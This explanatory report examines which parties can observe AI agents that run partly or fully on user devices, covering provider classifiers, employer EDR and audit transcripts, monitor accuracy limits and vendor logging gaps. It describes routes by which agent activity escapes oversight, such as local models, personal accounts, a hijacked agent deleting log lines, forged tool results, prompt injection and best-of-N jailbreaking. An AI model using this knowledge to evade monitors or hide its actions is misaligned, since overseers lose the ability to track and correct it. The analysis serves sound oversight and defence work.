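# Oversight blind spots when AI agents run partly on user devices

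## Which parts of an agent run on the device, and who can see them

An AI agent is software in which a language model picks actions, such as reading a file or running a command, and ordinary programs carry them out, whereas a chatbot only returns text. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026), a paper on finding unapproved agents on company laptops, counts a program as an agent if it reaches a language model, runs a loop that turns the model's output into actions, and has tools such as a shell (the program that runs typed commands), the file system or a browser. Commercial coding assistants meet this definition, and so does a home-made script of a few dozen lines.

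The parts of an agent can run on different machines, and where each part runs largely determines who has a record of what the agent did. Three parties have an interest in that record: the provider, the company that develops the model and usually runs it on its own servers; the deploying organisation, typically an employer that manages its staff's laptops; and the user. One party may be able to follow an agent line by line while another sees almost nothing, so calling an agent "private" or "unmonitored" means little without naming the observer.

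The word "local" is especially confusing because a coding agent that runs on a laptop often still relies on a model in the provider's data centre. Every prompt, proposed action and result sent back from the laptop then passes through the provider's servers. This can leave the employer with very little information about the session, even though the provider sees much of it.

### One request, from prompt to finished action

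*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) follows a request through Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent. The user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README, the text file that introduces the project.

The program on the laptop puts the user's request at the end of a package that also contains general instructions for the model, a list of the available tools, a description of which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask permission, and the current folder. It sends the package to OpenAI's servers, where the model runs. The model returns a tool call, which is a structured request for an action. Here it names the shell tool and a command that prints the README. Nothing has happened to the user's files yet, because a model can only output text. The program runs the command, adds the tool call and the text of the file to the package, and sends it all to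 the model again. The model may next output an edit, which the program makes and reports in the same way. This continues until the model outputs an ordinary message, for instance that the diagram is in place, and control returns to the user. A single request can take hundreds of tool calls.

This cycle is the agent loop, and engineers call the program that runs it a harness. Codex's harness sends the conversation history with each request instead of relying on OpenAI's servers to remember it, partly because some customers have arrangements under which OpenAI stores none of their data. A request late in the session therefore contains nearly all of the session's history, including prompts, commands and file contents, although Codex replaces a long history with a compressed version once it passes a set length. But the only result the provider receives from each tool is the text that the tool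 returned. If a command alters forty files and prints only "done", the server receives only that word as the result.

Besides Codex's own tools, the list can include tools that users add through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools and data sources that Anthropic released in November 2024. The MCP server that provides these tools is often a small program that the agent starts on the same laptop, with the user's permissions. Codex runs its shell tool in a sandbox that limits the files and network addresses a command can reach. Bolin notes that the sandbox does not cover tools from MCP servers, which have to enforce their own limits.

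### Four arrangements

Products differ in how much of this machinery they put on the user's device.

| Arrangement | Model | Agent loop and tools | A current product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud agent | Provider's servers | Provider's servers | Claude Code cloud sessions |
| Hosted model with local tools | Provider's servers | User's device | Codex CLI |
| Hybrid | Small model on the device, larger one on servers | Varies by product | Perplexity Computer with Hybrid Compute |
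| Fully local | User's device | User's device | Perplexity Portable Computer |

Cloud sessions for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, became generally available in September 2026, according to an update to *Claude Code on the web* (2025). The user chooses a code repository on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and the service copies it to a virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) that Anthropic runs. The agent edits and tests the code there, then sends a branch back to GitHub for review. The user's laptop does almost none of the work, and the session keeps running after the user closes it. Organisations can also run these sessions on their own machines.

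Codex CLI runs the agent loop and tools on the user's laptop, while OpenAI hosts the model. Claude Code divides the work the same way when a user starts it in a terminal, where it can run any command the user could.

In a hybrid system, a small model on the device handles the requests it can, and a server handles the harder ones. A prompt that the small model answers by itself never passes through the checks on the server. Apple and Google use this pattern on phones. *Perplexity Computer's Local-First Approach to Agents* (Voorhees, 2026) describes another example, the Hybrid Compute feature that the AI search company Perplexity introduced in September 2026, which combines local models with frontier models in the cloud.

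Perplexity also sells a fully local agent. Nuñez (2026), in *Perplexity partners with Nvidia to launch Portable Computer*, reported that the model, the user's files and the work can all stay on hardware the user owns. The agent runs at first on Nvidia's DGX Spark desktop machine and on Linux computers with Nvidia graphics cards. Every task starts on the device. The system can still send data to the cloud, but it asks the user's permission first.

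A stricter version is easy to assemble. It needs an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, and a local runtime such as Ollama or LM Studio, which loads the model and answers requests from other programs on the same machine. The agent loop can be the same one that normally calls a hosted model. InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) describes Codex as model-agnostic, and Bolin explains that the server address is a setting, so any server with the same interface will work. According to Canale and Soulis, most agents let the user switch servers by changing a single environment variable. The user can then run the same program on the laptop without involving the provider.

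Users can also move an agent's work from the laptop to the company's machines. If a user of GitHub's Copilot agent adds one word to the command that starts it, the agent runs its commands on GitHub's machines instead. So knowing which product someone uses is not enough to know who can see the work.

### Three observers and the records they have by default

The provider of a hosted model starts with the most visibility into an agent. Chan's *Visibility into AI Agents* argues that companies that run agents for users are the natural place for monitoring, because they tend to have access to all of an agent's inputs and outputs. It expects visibility to be much harder to get when users run agents themselves. Claude Code on a laptop sends all prompts and model outputs to the model over the network, according to Anthropic's *Data usage* page. Anthropic's standard retention period for commercial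 customers is 30 days. For consumers it is 30 days, or five years if they let the company use their data to improve its models. When a customer uses Claude through a cloud company such as Amazon, the retained data may stay with that company instead.

Telemetry is data about a program's activity that the program automatically sends to another party, usually its maker. It is separate from the prompts sent to the model. Claude Code's telemetry covers matters such as speed, reliability and patterns of use, and Anthropic states that it includes no code or file paths. Users can turn it off, but their prompts must still reach the server for the model to answer, so the provider can still see the work those prompts contain.

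To observe the agent, the deploying organisation relies mostly on tools it bought for other purposes. One is endpoint detection and response (EDR), security software on each managed device that records which programs start, which files they touch and which network connections they open, and raises an alert when the pattern looks suspicious. In the README example, EDR could record that a process launched a command to print a file, but it would not record the user's request or the model's reason for choosing that command.

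Other corporate records contain even less information. Canale and Soulis write that an administrator monitoring the network sees an encrypted connection to a model service, often through a delivery network that unrelated websites share. The administrator cannot tell which program on the laptop opened the connection, and sees nothing from laptops outside the company network or from models that run locally. Software inventories list installed products, so they miss short scripts, which have no installer.

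Employers would like an audit log, a record of who did what and when that someone other than the actor can check later. Business software often gives administrators one, but agents do not always. In June 2026, Anthropic's desktop agent, Claude Cowork, ran its agent loop on the device and its code in a virtual machine that endpoint detection and response (EDR) tools could not monitor. Its activity did not appear in audit logs, according to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview*. An employer's zero-retention agreement also does not cover Claude Code sessions in which a developer signs in with a personal account.

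The user sees the screen and the permission requests, and often has the most complete record of the conversation. Claude Code, for example, writes each message, tool use and result to a plain text file in the user's home folder and keeps it for 30 days by default. An employer that manages the laptop could collect these files, but would have to set that up. The files also make a poor audit log, because the user can edit or delete them, and so can an agent allowed to run commands as the user.

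### What provider oversight consists of

The provider's position matters because providers can check traffic and act on it as well as store it. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes one large company's system, which begins with classifiers. These are additional models that check traffic during a conversation, each for a particular kind of harm. If a classifier flags a likely attempt to write malware, the system can add instructions that steer Claude's reply or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the reply.

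A classifier that looks at one exchange at a time will miss some misuse, however good it is. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one gets through. Espionage and extortion campaigns can also consist of requests that each look harmless. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives these cases as the reason the company began in June 2026 to keep prompts and outputs from its most capable models for 30 days, including those of business customers who previously had zero data retention. Anthropic's *Covered Models* page now offers eligible customers a temporary return to zero retention on the Fable models, with the live classifiers still running. Even under zero retention, Anthropic may keep a session flagged for a policy violation for up to two years.

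Human review comes after the automated checks. By default, no Anthropic employee can read the conversations retained under the June rule. A small group of approved employees can open them through a controlled route, for example after an automated flag, and the system records each access in an audit log that they cannot alter.

Investigators also link records across sessions and accounts. Anthropic uses software to summarise individual interactions and then analyse the summaries together, which can expose an automated influence operation even when no single message breaks a rule. This may lead to action against a whole group of accounts. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that OpenAI banned a cluster of ChatGPT accounts that promoted a self-described expert community called the International Burke Institute.

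Suspending accounts is the least targeted measure a provider has, and it is heavily used. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* page lists 11.4 million banned accounts for January to June 2026, with 398,000 appeals and 42,000 reversals. The total includes bans for breaching the terms of service and for use from unsupported countries, so it doesn't measure how many dangerous uses were caught by reading traffic. A ban also works only on people who need the provider's servers. Someone who has already downloaded an open-weight model can keep running it.

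Providers have begun to run these checks on data that customers hold themselves. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system in which the customer can keep the monitoring records in its own cloud account, while Anthropic's software searches a rolling window of them for signs of serious misuse or stolen credentials. Flags go to the customer's staff, and no Anthropic employee has to review them. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews a similar design, in which the customer also holds the records and OpenAI's staff can no longer see the content, even when the system flags it. However, OpenAI does receive the category and severity of each alert and can act on the account. Both designs still depend on the agent sending its requests to a hosted model.

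## What system design alone says is lost

A provider's checks fail on requests that never reach its servers. This follows from where the parts of the system run, without any need for data, and the same kind of reasoning shows fairly precisely what else each party loses.

### One task in ten events

Suppose an employee asks an agent to total forty invoices by supplier and email the result to a colleague. The employer manages the laptop, runs EDR on it, and runs the company's mail server. The agent lists the files in the folder, reads one invoice to learn its layout, and writes a short script to read all forty. The script prints one line of totals, and the agent emails them to the colleague.

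The table shows which observers could record each event: the provider (P), the deploying organisation (O) and the user (U). A capital letter means the observer has the content, while a small letter means it has only a trace, such as a process starting or a message that a file was saved. In the hybrid column, a small model on the laptop does everything except write the script, which it leaves to a hosted model.

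| Event | Cloud agent | Hosted model, local tools | Hybrid | Fully local |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The user types the request | P, U | P, U | U | U |
| 2. The model asks for a list of files | P, U | P, U | U | U |
| 3. The program returns forty file names | P, U | P, o, U | o, U | o, U |
| 4. The program returns the text of one invoice | P, U | P, o, U | o, U | o, U |
| 5. The model writes the script | P, U | P, U | P, U | U |
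| 6. The program saves the script | P, U | p, o, U | o, U | o, U |
| 7. The script runs and opens forty invoices | P | o | o | o |
| 8. The script prints one line of totals | P, U | P, U | U | U |
| 9. The model writes the email | P, U | P, U | U | U |
| 10. The email goes out | P, O, U | p, O, U | O, U | O, U |

Local execution matters most at event 7. With a hosted model and local tools, the provider receives the script at event 5 and its output at event 8. In between, it receives only a message that the program saved the file. The provider can usually work out what happened from these, but not always. Suppose the script loads a helper module already on the laptop, which an attacker has altered to also upload every invoice to an outside server. The script's text and the line of totals would be unchanged, so the provider's records would be identical to those of an ordinary session. EDR could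 record the upload as a network connection opened by the script's process.

Developers sometimes choose this arrangement. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* recommends that agents write code to call their tools, partly because intermediate results then stay where the code runs and the model receives only what the code logs or returns. This protects privacy, as Anthropic says, because thirty-nine of the forty invoices never leave the laptop, but it also means the provider's classifiers can't check them.

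A single session can also mix the two. According to Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude*, web search runs on Anthropic's own infrastructure, while the shell and the text editor run in the customer's application. The provider can therefore record a search from start to finish, but for a shell command it can record only the returned text. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes an option with a similar split for cloud agents, in which Anthropic runs the agent loop and the customer runs the tools on machines it controls, with its own audit logging. The customer then has the better record of event 7.

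The organisation's entries are the same in the last three columns. Once the tools run on the laptop, moving the model there too costs the provider much of its visibility but doesn't reduce the employer's, because the employer never had the prompts. An employer that moves staff from a cloud agent to a local one gains a little visibility, because its EDR now covers the machine where the script runs.

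### Losses other than content

An observer can keep the content of a session and still lose the ability to connect it with others. For example, a group might use 200 laptops to send fake payment reminders to 5,000 firms. Each laptop poses as a different supplier and writes 25 polite reminders that name a bank account, about as many as a real accounts clerk might write in a morning. If the model is hosted, the provider can compare the sessions and find that 200 supposedly unrelated suppliers share one bank account. If the model runs on the laptops, each one holds only its own 25 unremarkable reminders, and nobody outside the group can compare them across laptops. An employer could pool records from laptops it owns, but the fraudsters own these ones.

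*Clio* (2024), a paper on the software that Anthropic uses to compare conversations, describes a real case in which the software found many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke a rule, but investigators concluded that the accounts were working together and removed them. *Magnet* (2026) found that checks that treat each session separately can miss a user who builds up a harmful capability through harmless-looking subtasks in different sessions. A provider also can't see all of the work if someone divides it among several companies' models.

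Retention is separate from access. A filter can stop a message as it passes and leave no record of it, so Chan and colleagues treat real-time monitoring and logging as different measures. Some harms become visible only long afterwards. In their example, an agent screens, interviews and hires staff for years, and bias may show up only in the pattern of all its decisions. Investigators might need logs that outlast the agent, and might have to combine the logs of several agents if one continued another's work. On a laptop, the provider loses control over how long a log lasts, because that depends on the user's habits and the program's default settings. The log could last longer than the provider would have kept it.

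The record loses integrity because both the user and the agent can change the session file on the laptop. A hijacked agent could delete the lines that would expose it, but it could not alter the provider's copy of the prompts or the mail server's copy of the email. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) proves more generally that a system that controls one channel can hide only what the channels beyond its influence fail to distinguish, provided that the evaluator compares the channels. A fully local arrangement has no provider's copy, which leaves EDR and the mail server. Tamper-evident logs can expose later edits, but they can't correct an entry that was false when the program wrote it. The provider's copy has the same weakness because it accurately records what the laptop sent, and a user who controls the agent loop can send made-up tool results.

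The last thing lost is the power to respond. A company that hosts a model can suspend an account, change the model for everyone at once, or withdraw it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. After outside evaluators found that an April 2025 update to GPT-4o was excessively flattering and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month, because it has no control over the copies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that hosting sites can remove a model, which deters many casual users. However, the developer can't make people who already have a copy install a fix.

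If only the tools run locally, the provider keeps more of its power to intervene. Suspending the account stops the model from choosing further actions, but a script already running on the laptop will continue, and the provider can't restore a file the script has deleted. An employer that manages the laptop may be able to disconnect it from the network, whichever model the agent uses.

### A limit on every detector

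Some of the missing content is beyond the reach of any detector, as a short argument shows. Let T be the full trace of a session, including every prompt, action, file and connection. An observer has only g(T), the part of T that its records preserve. A detector d working from those records gives the verdict d(g(T)). Anyone with all of T could extract g(T), apply d and get the same verdict, so the best detector with partial records can't beat the best detector with the full trace.

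If a harmful trace and a harmless one leave the same records, the detector has to treat them alike, whether it flags both, flags neither or flags at random. The altered helper module puts the provider in this position, and a better classifier would not help.

Often the records overlap without being identical. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, uses a standard result from statistics to say how much a monitor can then achieve:

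balanced accuracy ≤ ½ + ½ TV(P₀, P₁)

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of harmful sessions the monitor flags and the share of harmless sessions it lets through. P₀ and P₁ are the probability distributions of the records left by harmless and harmful sessions. TV, the total-variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that P₀ and P₁ assign to the same set of records. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. If a monitor flags the set of records A, its balanced accuracy is ½[P₁(A) + 1 − P₀(A)], or ½ + ½[P₁(A) − P₀(A)]. That last difference cannot exceed TV, so balanced accuracy is at most ½ + ½TV.

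Suppose the altered module crashes in 20% of the thefts and prints an error that never appears otherwise, while in the other 80% the provider's records look normal. TV is then 0.2, and the highest possible balanced accuracy is 0.6. A monitor that flags the error achieves this by catching a fifth of the thefts and raising no false alarms.

Actual monitors can fall well short of this limit. Xu tested nine language models as monitors of an assistant that sometimes gave a user another customer's data. When the leaked value looked just like the user's own, the models performed at chance, as any monitor would. When the leak was obvious, such as a blood group given as a delivery address, a 20-line program caught every case, but the models averaged only 60.9%. In a related test, telling them what to check raised their average from 58.9% to 83.8%. The models ranged from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4o and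 Claude Sonnet 4, which are old by now, so current ones may use the evidence better, though the limit applies to any monitor. One therefore has to check whether the records contained the evidence before blaming an architecture for a missed case.

*The Agent Knew* (2026) proves that until the decisive fact appears in the agent's context, no monitor of that context does better than chance, even one that reads the model's internal activations. It proposes a second channel that fetches the fact before the agent acts. In the invoice task, this could mean comparing the helper module with a trusted copy before the script runs.

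The choice of second channel matters because, as Mahran shows, an extra monitor sharpens an evaluation only if it separates two cases that the existing monitors confuse. A second classifier reading the provider's transcript would still confuse the theft with the ordinary session, but EDR's record of the upload could separate them. EDR has its own semantic gap, because an upload by a thief and a backup that the user asked for can leave the same pattern of activity.

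### One harmful session in ten thousand

Even with good records, an observer can struggle to find harmful sessions if they are rare. Suppose a company's staff run 10,000 agent sessions a day, and one is harmful. A detector always catches that one but also flags 1% of the others. That is about 100 false alarms a day (9,999 × 0.01), so only about one alarm in 101 is genuine. If each alarm takes fifteen minutes to review, the company needs about 25 hours of review a day to find one case. For half the alarms to be genuine, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.01%.

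Security researchers have long known about this problem. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy*, explained it with a medical test that is 99% accurate and a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. Axelsson applied the same arithmetic to software that detects intruders on computer networks.

Detectors for AI agents also have this problem. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tested a detector with an AUROC of 0.879, meaning that it ranked a random attack above a random non-attack 88% of the time. At a setting meant to catch 80% of attacks, and with attacks making up 2% of sessions, it raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one. If attacks made up 0.1% of sessions, only 0.4% of the alerts would be genuine. The detector flagged 12% of ordinary harmless sessions, but 39% of harmless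 sessions chosen to be hard to classify. Another detector in the comparison, which scores the words in a session, performed better, with more than half its alerts genuine at the 2% attack rate.

Adding a second source of evidence helps far more than adding to the first. If another check also flags 1% of harmless sessions, and its mistakes are independent of the first detector's, only about one harmless session a day will fail both. Two classifiers reading the same transcript are unlikely to make independent mistakes. A transcript check and an EDR check are more likely to, but moving the model to the device removes the provider's transcript check.

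### Proposals for visibility, and agents outside their reach

In 2024, Chan and colleagues made the first systematic attempt to set out what information people would need to govern agents. They call this visibility, which means knowing who uses agents, where, why and how. They propose three measures.

An agent identifier is a label on an agent's output showing the recipient that an agent is involved, and perhaps which one. For example, it could be a header on a request to a bank, linked to a card listing the agent's user, permissions and tools. If someone reported a scam, a regulator could look up the card and ask the company running the agent to investigate or shut it down. Real-time monitoring flags problems as they happen and suits clear rules, such as spending limits. Activity logs help people work out afterwards what went wrong. Both the company running the agent and the services the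 agent uses can keep them. The company's logs help explain how a tool affected the agent, while the service's logs are better for showing what effects the tool itself had.

All three measures depend mainly on what Chan and colleagues call the deployer, the company that runs the agent or its model as a service. The deployer is usually the provider, not the user's employer. Chan and colleagues expected deployers to handle a substantial share of agent activity, partly because the most capable models were available only through them. That reason is weaker today. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the leading open-weight models are less than a year behind the leading closed ones, although the largest open-weight models need far more memory than an ordinary laptop has.

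Someone who runs a downloaded agent on their own hardware bypasses the deployer and can leave the identifier off or attach a misleading one. *AI Identity* (2026) points out that anyone with a model's weights can run many copies, so nobody can enforce a unique identity for each copy without tying it to particular hardware. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), a follow-up to the visibility paper, argues that identifiers could link an agent to the sub-agents it creates, but warns that attackers could steal them. There is also no company in the middle to monitor the agent in real time. Logs may still exist, but the user decides whether to keep them and who can see them.

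Chan and colleagues suggest two partial remedies. Cloud computing companies could look for customers running large deployments of agents and ask them to prove that they have visibility measures in place. This would not catch the 200 laptops in the reminder fraud. Online services could also refuse agents that lack a trusted identifier. A bank is well placed to do this, since the money has to pass through it wherever the model runs. But an agent might get round the rule by using the bank's website as a person would, and checks that a customer is human also reduce privacy. Chan and colleagues also worry about concentrated power. If useful services accepted only agents from approved companies, users would have to tolerate whatever level of logging those companies chose.

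*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) adds reasons to doubt how much monitoring can achieve. It draws on economics and the law of agency, which have long dealt with people who know more than those they act for. Clients often hire experts for skills they lack themselves, so they can't fully check the work. AI agents make this worse by acting faster and on a larger scale than people can follow. Other AI systems could do the checking, but they can fail in the same ways. Monitoring also only identifies problems, so someone must still be able to stop them.

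Kolt also notes that AI agents have an advantage over human ones, because their developers can design them to record their activities automatically and in detail. A log of the invoice task can be just as detailed on a laptop as in the cloud, but on the laptop the user holds it.

Later papers have found gaps in the visibility programme. *Auditable Agents* (2026) notes that Chan and colleagues outline mechanisms without building a complete audit system. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) reviewed 63 public papers, benchmarks and engineering notes about agents, of which 37 clearly included monitoring or traces. It argues that knowing an agent called a service is not enough to establish who authorised the call or whether anybody checked the result. In the invoice task, a log could show that the employee approved the email but not whether the employee had read it.

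Other developers have moved the controls to the machine where the agent runs. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes Nvidia's OpenShell, open-source software that puts each agent in a sandbox and uses the operating system's core to limit which files it can open. A separate component sets the rules and receives the logs. An employer could use software like this to get some of what EDR can't provide. It would not help against people who run agents on their own machines and don't want to install it.

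### How often the losses matter

None of this reasoning shows how often harmful sessions would go undetected because a model moved to the device. That depends on how many harmful sessions take place there (H), the chance that the provider would have caught each one (c), and the chance that someone else catches it anyway (s). If the two chances are independent, the move adds H × c × (1 − s) undetected cases. With 1,000 harmful sessions a year, a provider that would have caught 5% of them, and other observers who catch 80%, the move lets 10 cases through. If the provider would have caught 60% and the others catch 10%, the same architecture lets 540 through.

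Providers' own data can't supply all of these numbers. *Clio* covers conversations on Anthropic's service but not what people later do with the answers, and it cannot prove that a kind of misuse is absent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* runs into a similar difficulty with the marginal risk of open-weight models, meaning the risk they add to what existing models and other technologies already pose. This risk is hard to estimate and depends on the context. A series of releases that each add only a little risk can also produce a large increase overall.

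## What vendors document about hosted models that act on local machines

In March 2026, employers could get no audit record of what their staff did with Claude Cowork. By November, employers on Anthropic's Enterprise plan could fetch nearly complete transcripts of Cowork sessions, including sessions whose agent loop still ran on a laptop. Much of the earlier blind spot must therefore have come from what Anthropic chose to record for its customers rather than from where the loop ran.

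Most of the evidence comes from vendors' own documentation. A vendor that says its product doesn't record something is probably telling the truth, since the admission can hurt sales. Its claims about what the product does record are weaker evidence until someone checks them in a test session.

### Cowork without an audit trail

Cowork launched in January 2026 as a research preview in Claude's desktop app. A user connects a folder and describes the result they want, such as an expense report made from photos of receipts. The agent then reads, creates, changes and deletes files until it has finished.

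Anthropic's *Use Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans*, as it stood in March 2026, warned that Cowork activity did not appear in audit logs, data exports or the Compliance API. The Compliance API lets an organisation's own software fetch records of how its staff use Claude. Cowork kept its conversation history on users' computers, where administrators could not manage or export it centrally. Anthropic advised organisations that needed audit trails not to enable Cowork for regulated work. But Cowork was on by default, and an organisation could turn it off only for everyone at once.

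Employers could still track usage, costs and tool activity through OpenTelemetry, an open standard for exporting events from software to a monitoring system that the customer chooses. But Anthropic said this did not replace audit logging.

Syracuse University's *Claude Cowork*, a page from February 2026, explains why the university was keeping Cowork disabled for everyone in its Claude Enterprise organisation. Its most critical concern was the missing audit coverage, because the university would not know which files Cowork opened and could not investigate incidents or watch for misuse. It was also concerned that locally stored conversations might stay on a laptop indefinitely or disappear when someone wiped the machine, and that staff might connect a folder of student records without understanding how much access they were giving. The university also cited prompt injection, in which instructions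 hidden in a file or website redirect the agent, as well as the all-or-nothing switch for enabling Cowork and the product's status as a research preview.

Syracuse University offered its staff Claude Code and described it as covered by enterprise audit infrastructure. Yet Anthropic did not add the content of Claude Code sessions to the Compliance API until August. The university may have meant other records, such as sign-ins, but those show only that someone used an agent, not what the agent did.

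Dartmouth College's *Claude Cowork Safety and Best Practices* advises staff to connect only the folders a task needs, and to keep financial records and passwords out of them. These precautions may prevent some accidents, but they give the college no way to find out about the accidents that still happen.

### A virtual machine closed to security software

By June 2026 Anthropic was moving Cowork customers to a design with two environments on each laptop. Anthropic explains that the agent loop runs as an ordinary program on the laptop's operating system. It handles the conversation, reads and writes files in connected folders, fetches web pages and runs local MCP servers. Shell commands and any code Claude writes run in a separate Linux virtual machine, which has its own network filter.

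Cowork's virtual machine protects the laptop from faulty or malicious code. Anthropic says the virtual machine also excludes endpoint detection and response (EDR) tools "by design", and tells customers who depend on endpoint visibility to consider this before they adopt Cowork.

In the invoice task, this removes the employer's best evidence. EDR could still record the native program listing the folder and reading the first invoice, but the script that opens all forty runs inside the virtual machine. If an altered helper module uploaded the invoices from there, EDR could at most attribute some network traffic to the virtual machine as a whole. The network filter partly makes up for this lost detection because it might block the upload, but only if the organisation's settings forbid the destination.

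Anthropic has since moved much of Cowork off the laptop. According to the October 2026 version of Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*, sessions run in the cloud by default, and local execution remains for existing desktop deployments. On the individual Pro and Max plans, only tasks that users started on the device before October 6 still run there. When a cloud session needs a local file, it requests the file from the desktop app, and Anthropic's servers then process the contents. EDR can't observe the cloud machine either, so the employer loses almost no visibility into the code that Cowork executes.

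### Transcripts for Enterprise customers

Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* announced the main change in August 2026. In a beta for Enterprise customers, compliance staff could fetch prompts, responses and tool calls from both products, with the user's verified identity and the time of each message.

Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts* explains that the company records each local session on its own servers as the session's requests reach the model, so it did not have to install anything on laptops to provide the transcripts. The employer therefore gets much of what Anthropic received, and nothing more. The transcripts show what a user asked Claude to do and what Claude returned, but "not what occurred on the device", so thirty-nine of the forty invoices would be missing from them too.

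The employer's copy also omits some of what did reach the server: the model's reasoning, the program's general instructions to the model, the definitions of the available tools, and all images and PDFs. It cuts off long tool inputs and results at 10,000 bytes unless the reviewer asks for more, up to about a megabyte. Claude Science, an Anthropic research app, contacts outside services from within code, so the default limit can cut off a long script before the line that contacts the service.

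Anthropic has a partial defence against a program on the laptop that sends a false conversation history. It compares the history with the responses it captured and marks any reply it can't match as unverified. It can't detect made-up tool results this way.

Anthropic keeps these transcripts for six years by default, or for whatever period the organisation has set for its conversations. It doesn't mask passwords or personal data in them, so an employer that turns on the Compliance API to investigate leaks also acquires a large store of sensitive material that could leak.

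The transcripts meet Syracuse's main objection but would not have met all of its objections. By late October, Anthropic also let Enterprise customers enable Cowork for particular teams. Administrators still could not centrally manage or delete the history on users' computers, and Anthropic still described the risk of prompt injection as "non-zero".

### Sessions that leave no transcript

Whether a session gets a transcript depends on the customer's plan, the account the user signs in with and how requests reach the model. Anthropic's Compliance API is off by default, and only the organisation's Primary Owner, its most senior administrator, can turn it on. Sessions that ended before capture began do not appear.

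Anthropic offers the Compliance API only to Enterprise customers and to developers on the Claude Platform, its service for building software with Claude, so Team customers can't use it. Developers get much less data than Enterprise customers. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Compliance API integrations* states that developers can fetch administrative events, such as the creation of an access key, but not prompts or responses. If an employee runs Cowork on a personal plan, even on a company laptop, the employer also gets no transcript, though Anthropic still receives the conversation.

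A developer can keep Claude Code work out of the record by signing in with an access key instead of an Enterprise account, or by using the model through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Anthropic's *Compliance API FAQ* lists only administrative and resource events for work done with an access key. Employers can reduce this gap with managed settings that force Claude Code users to sign in to the company's organisation. Anthropic recommends doing this to customers with zero data retention.

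Claude Code's cloud sessions are also missing, even though they run entirely on Anthropic's machines. Organisations that have enabled Anthropic's settings for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, get local transcripts only for Cowork and Claude Code, and only for 30 days.

An employer can also miss sessions that Anthropic did capture. New messages take a short time to appear in the system. If a monitoring program requests only sessions updated since its last check, it can permanently miss one whose final message had not yet appeared. Anthropic tells customers to make the periods covered by consecutive checks overlap by a few minutes.

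### Event logs sent from the laptop

OpenTelemetry gives employers a second record of Cowork activity, and Team customers can use it too. Cowork's exporter normally runs on the user's device and sends events over the device's connection to a server the employer runs. Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry* states that no data flows until an administrator enters that server's address.

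In current versions of the desktop app, the events then contain only metadata: which tool Claude used, how long it took, whether it succeeded, and whether the user approved the action or an existing permission allowed it. A shared identifier links each event to the prompt that triggered it. To collect the text of prompts, Claude's responses or the inputs to tools, the administrator must install another setting on each device.

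Metadata can still be revealing. Whatever the administrator chooses, it includes the user's email address and the paths of connected folders, so a folder called "Divorce" would show up by name. Error messages can repeat part of a request. Some older versions of the app also send prompts, responses and tool inputs if the administrator hasn't configured the content setting. An employer may therefore be collecting its staff's conversations when it thinks it is collecting only metadata, unless it explicitly sets the list of permitted content to empty.

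Cowork sessions that users start on the web or a phone export metadata but no content, as do scheduled tasks in the cloud. Anthropic says the settings don't apply to sessions in the desktop app's Code tab. Claude Code has a separate export, which is off until someone enables it and chooses a destination.

The two records have different weaknesses. Someone who controls the laptop might be able to block the exporter, but could not remove a transcript from Anthropic's servers. The export stays under the employer's control, though, and includes device details that transcripts lack. Security companies now combine such records. CrowdStrike, for example, brings Claude activity from the Compliance API into the same platform as its endpoint alerts, and other firms sell sensors that monitor agents on the device. Combining the records helps connect a user's request to a file or network event, but it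 can't supply events from inside a virtual machine that none of the tools can inspect.

### Cursor and Codex

An employer that buys an agent with an audit log may get no record of the agent's work. Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI agents, offers an audit log on its Enterprise plan. According to Cursor's *Compliance and Monitoring*, the log covers sign-ins, membership, access keys and changes to settings, but not prompts, agent output or generated code. If a Cursor agent deleted a customer database, the log might show when the developer signed in and which MCP servers an administrator had allowed, but not the command that deleted the data.

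Cursor directs customers who want to log more to hooks, which are scripts that run at chosen moments, such as when a user submits a prompt. A script can forward the prompt to the employer's logging system. Cursor's sample script for code edits sends the file's name and the time but not the code, and the company advises customers to avoid logging content where possible. Enterprise customers can also export events through OpenTelemetry and choose whether to include conversations. The audit log records when an administrator changes this setting, which gives some protection against an employer's staff quietly extending their surveillance.

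OpenAI gives employers more content by default. OpenAI's *Governance* states that Codex customers can export prompts and responses, with the user, time and model for each. The service is for Enterprise and Edu customers. OpenAI keeps the logs for 30 days, so customers must download any they want to keep longer. OpenAI added Codex usage logs to its compliance system in December 2025, eight months before Anthropic's beta.

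OpenAI (2026) also described how its security team monitors Codex. Staff must sign in through the company's ChatGPT workspace so that their sessions reach its compliance logs. When EDR flags something unusual, Codex's logs provide the original request, the approvals and the tool results. An AI agent examines these and passes its analysis to people, who separate real incidents from normal behaviour and harmless mistakes. This is a practical answer to the semantic gap, but OpenAI published no figures on how many incidents the system catches or false alarms it raises.

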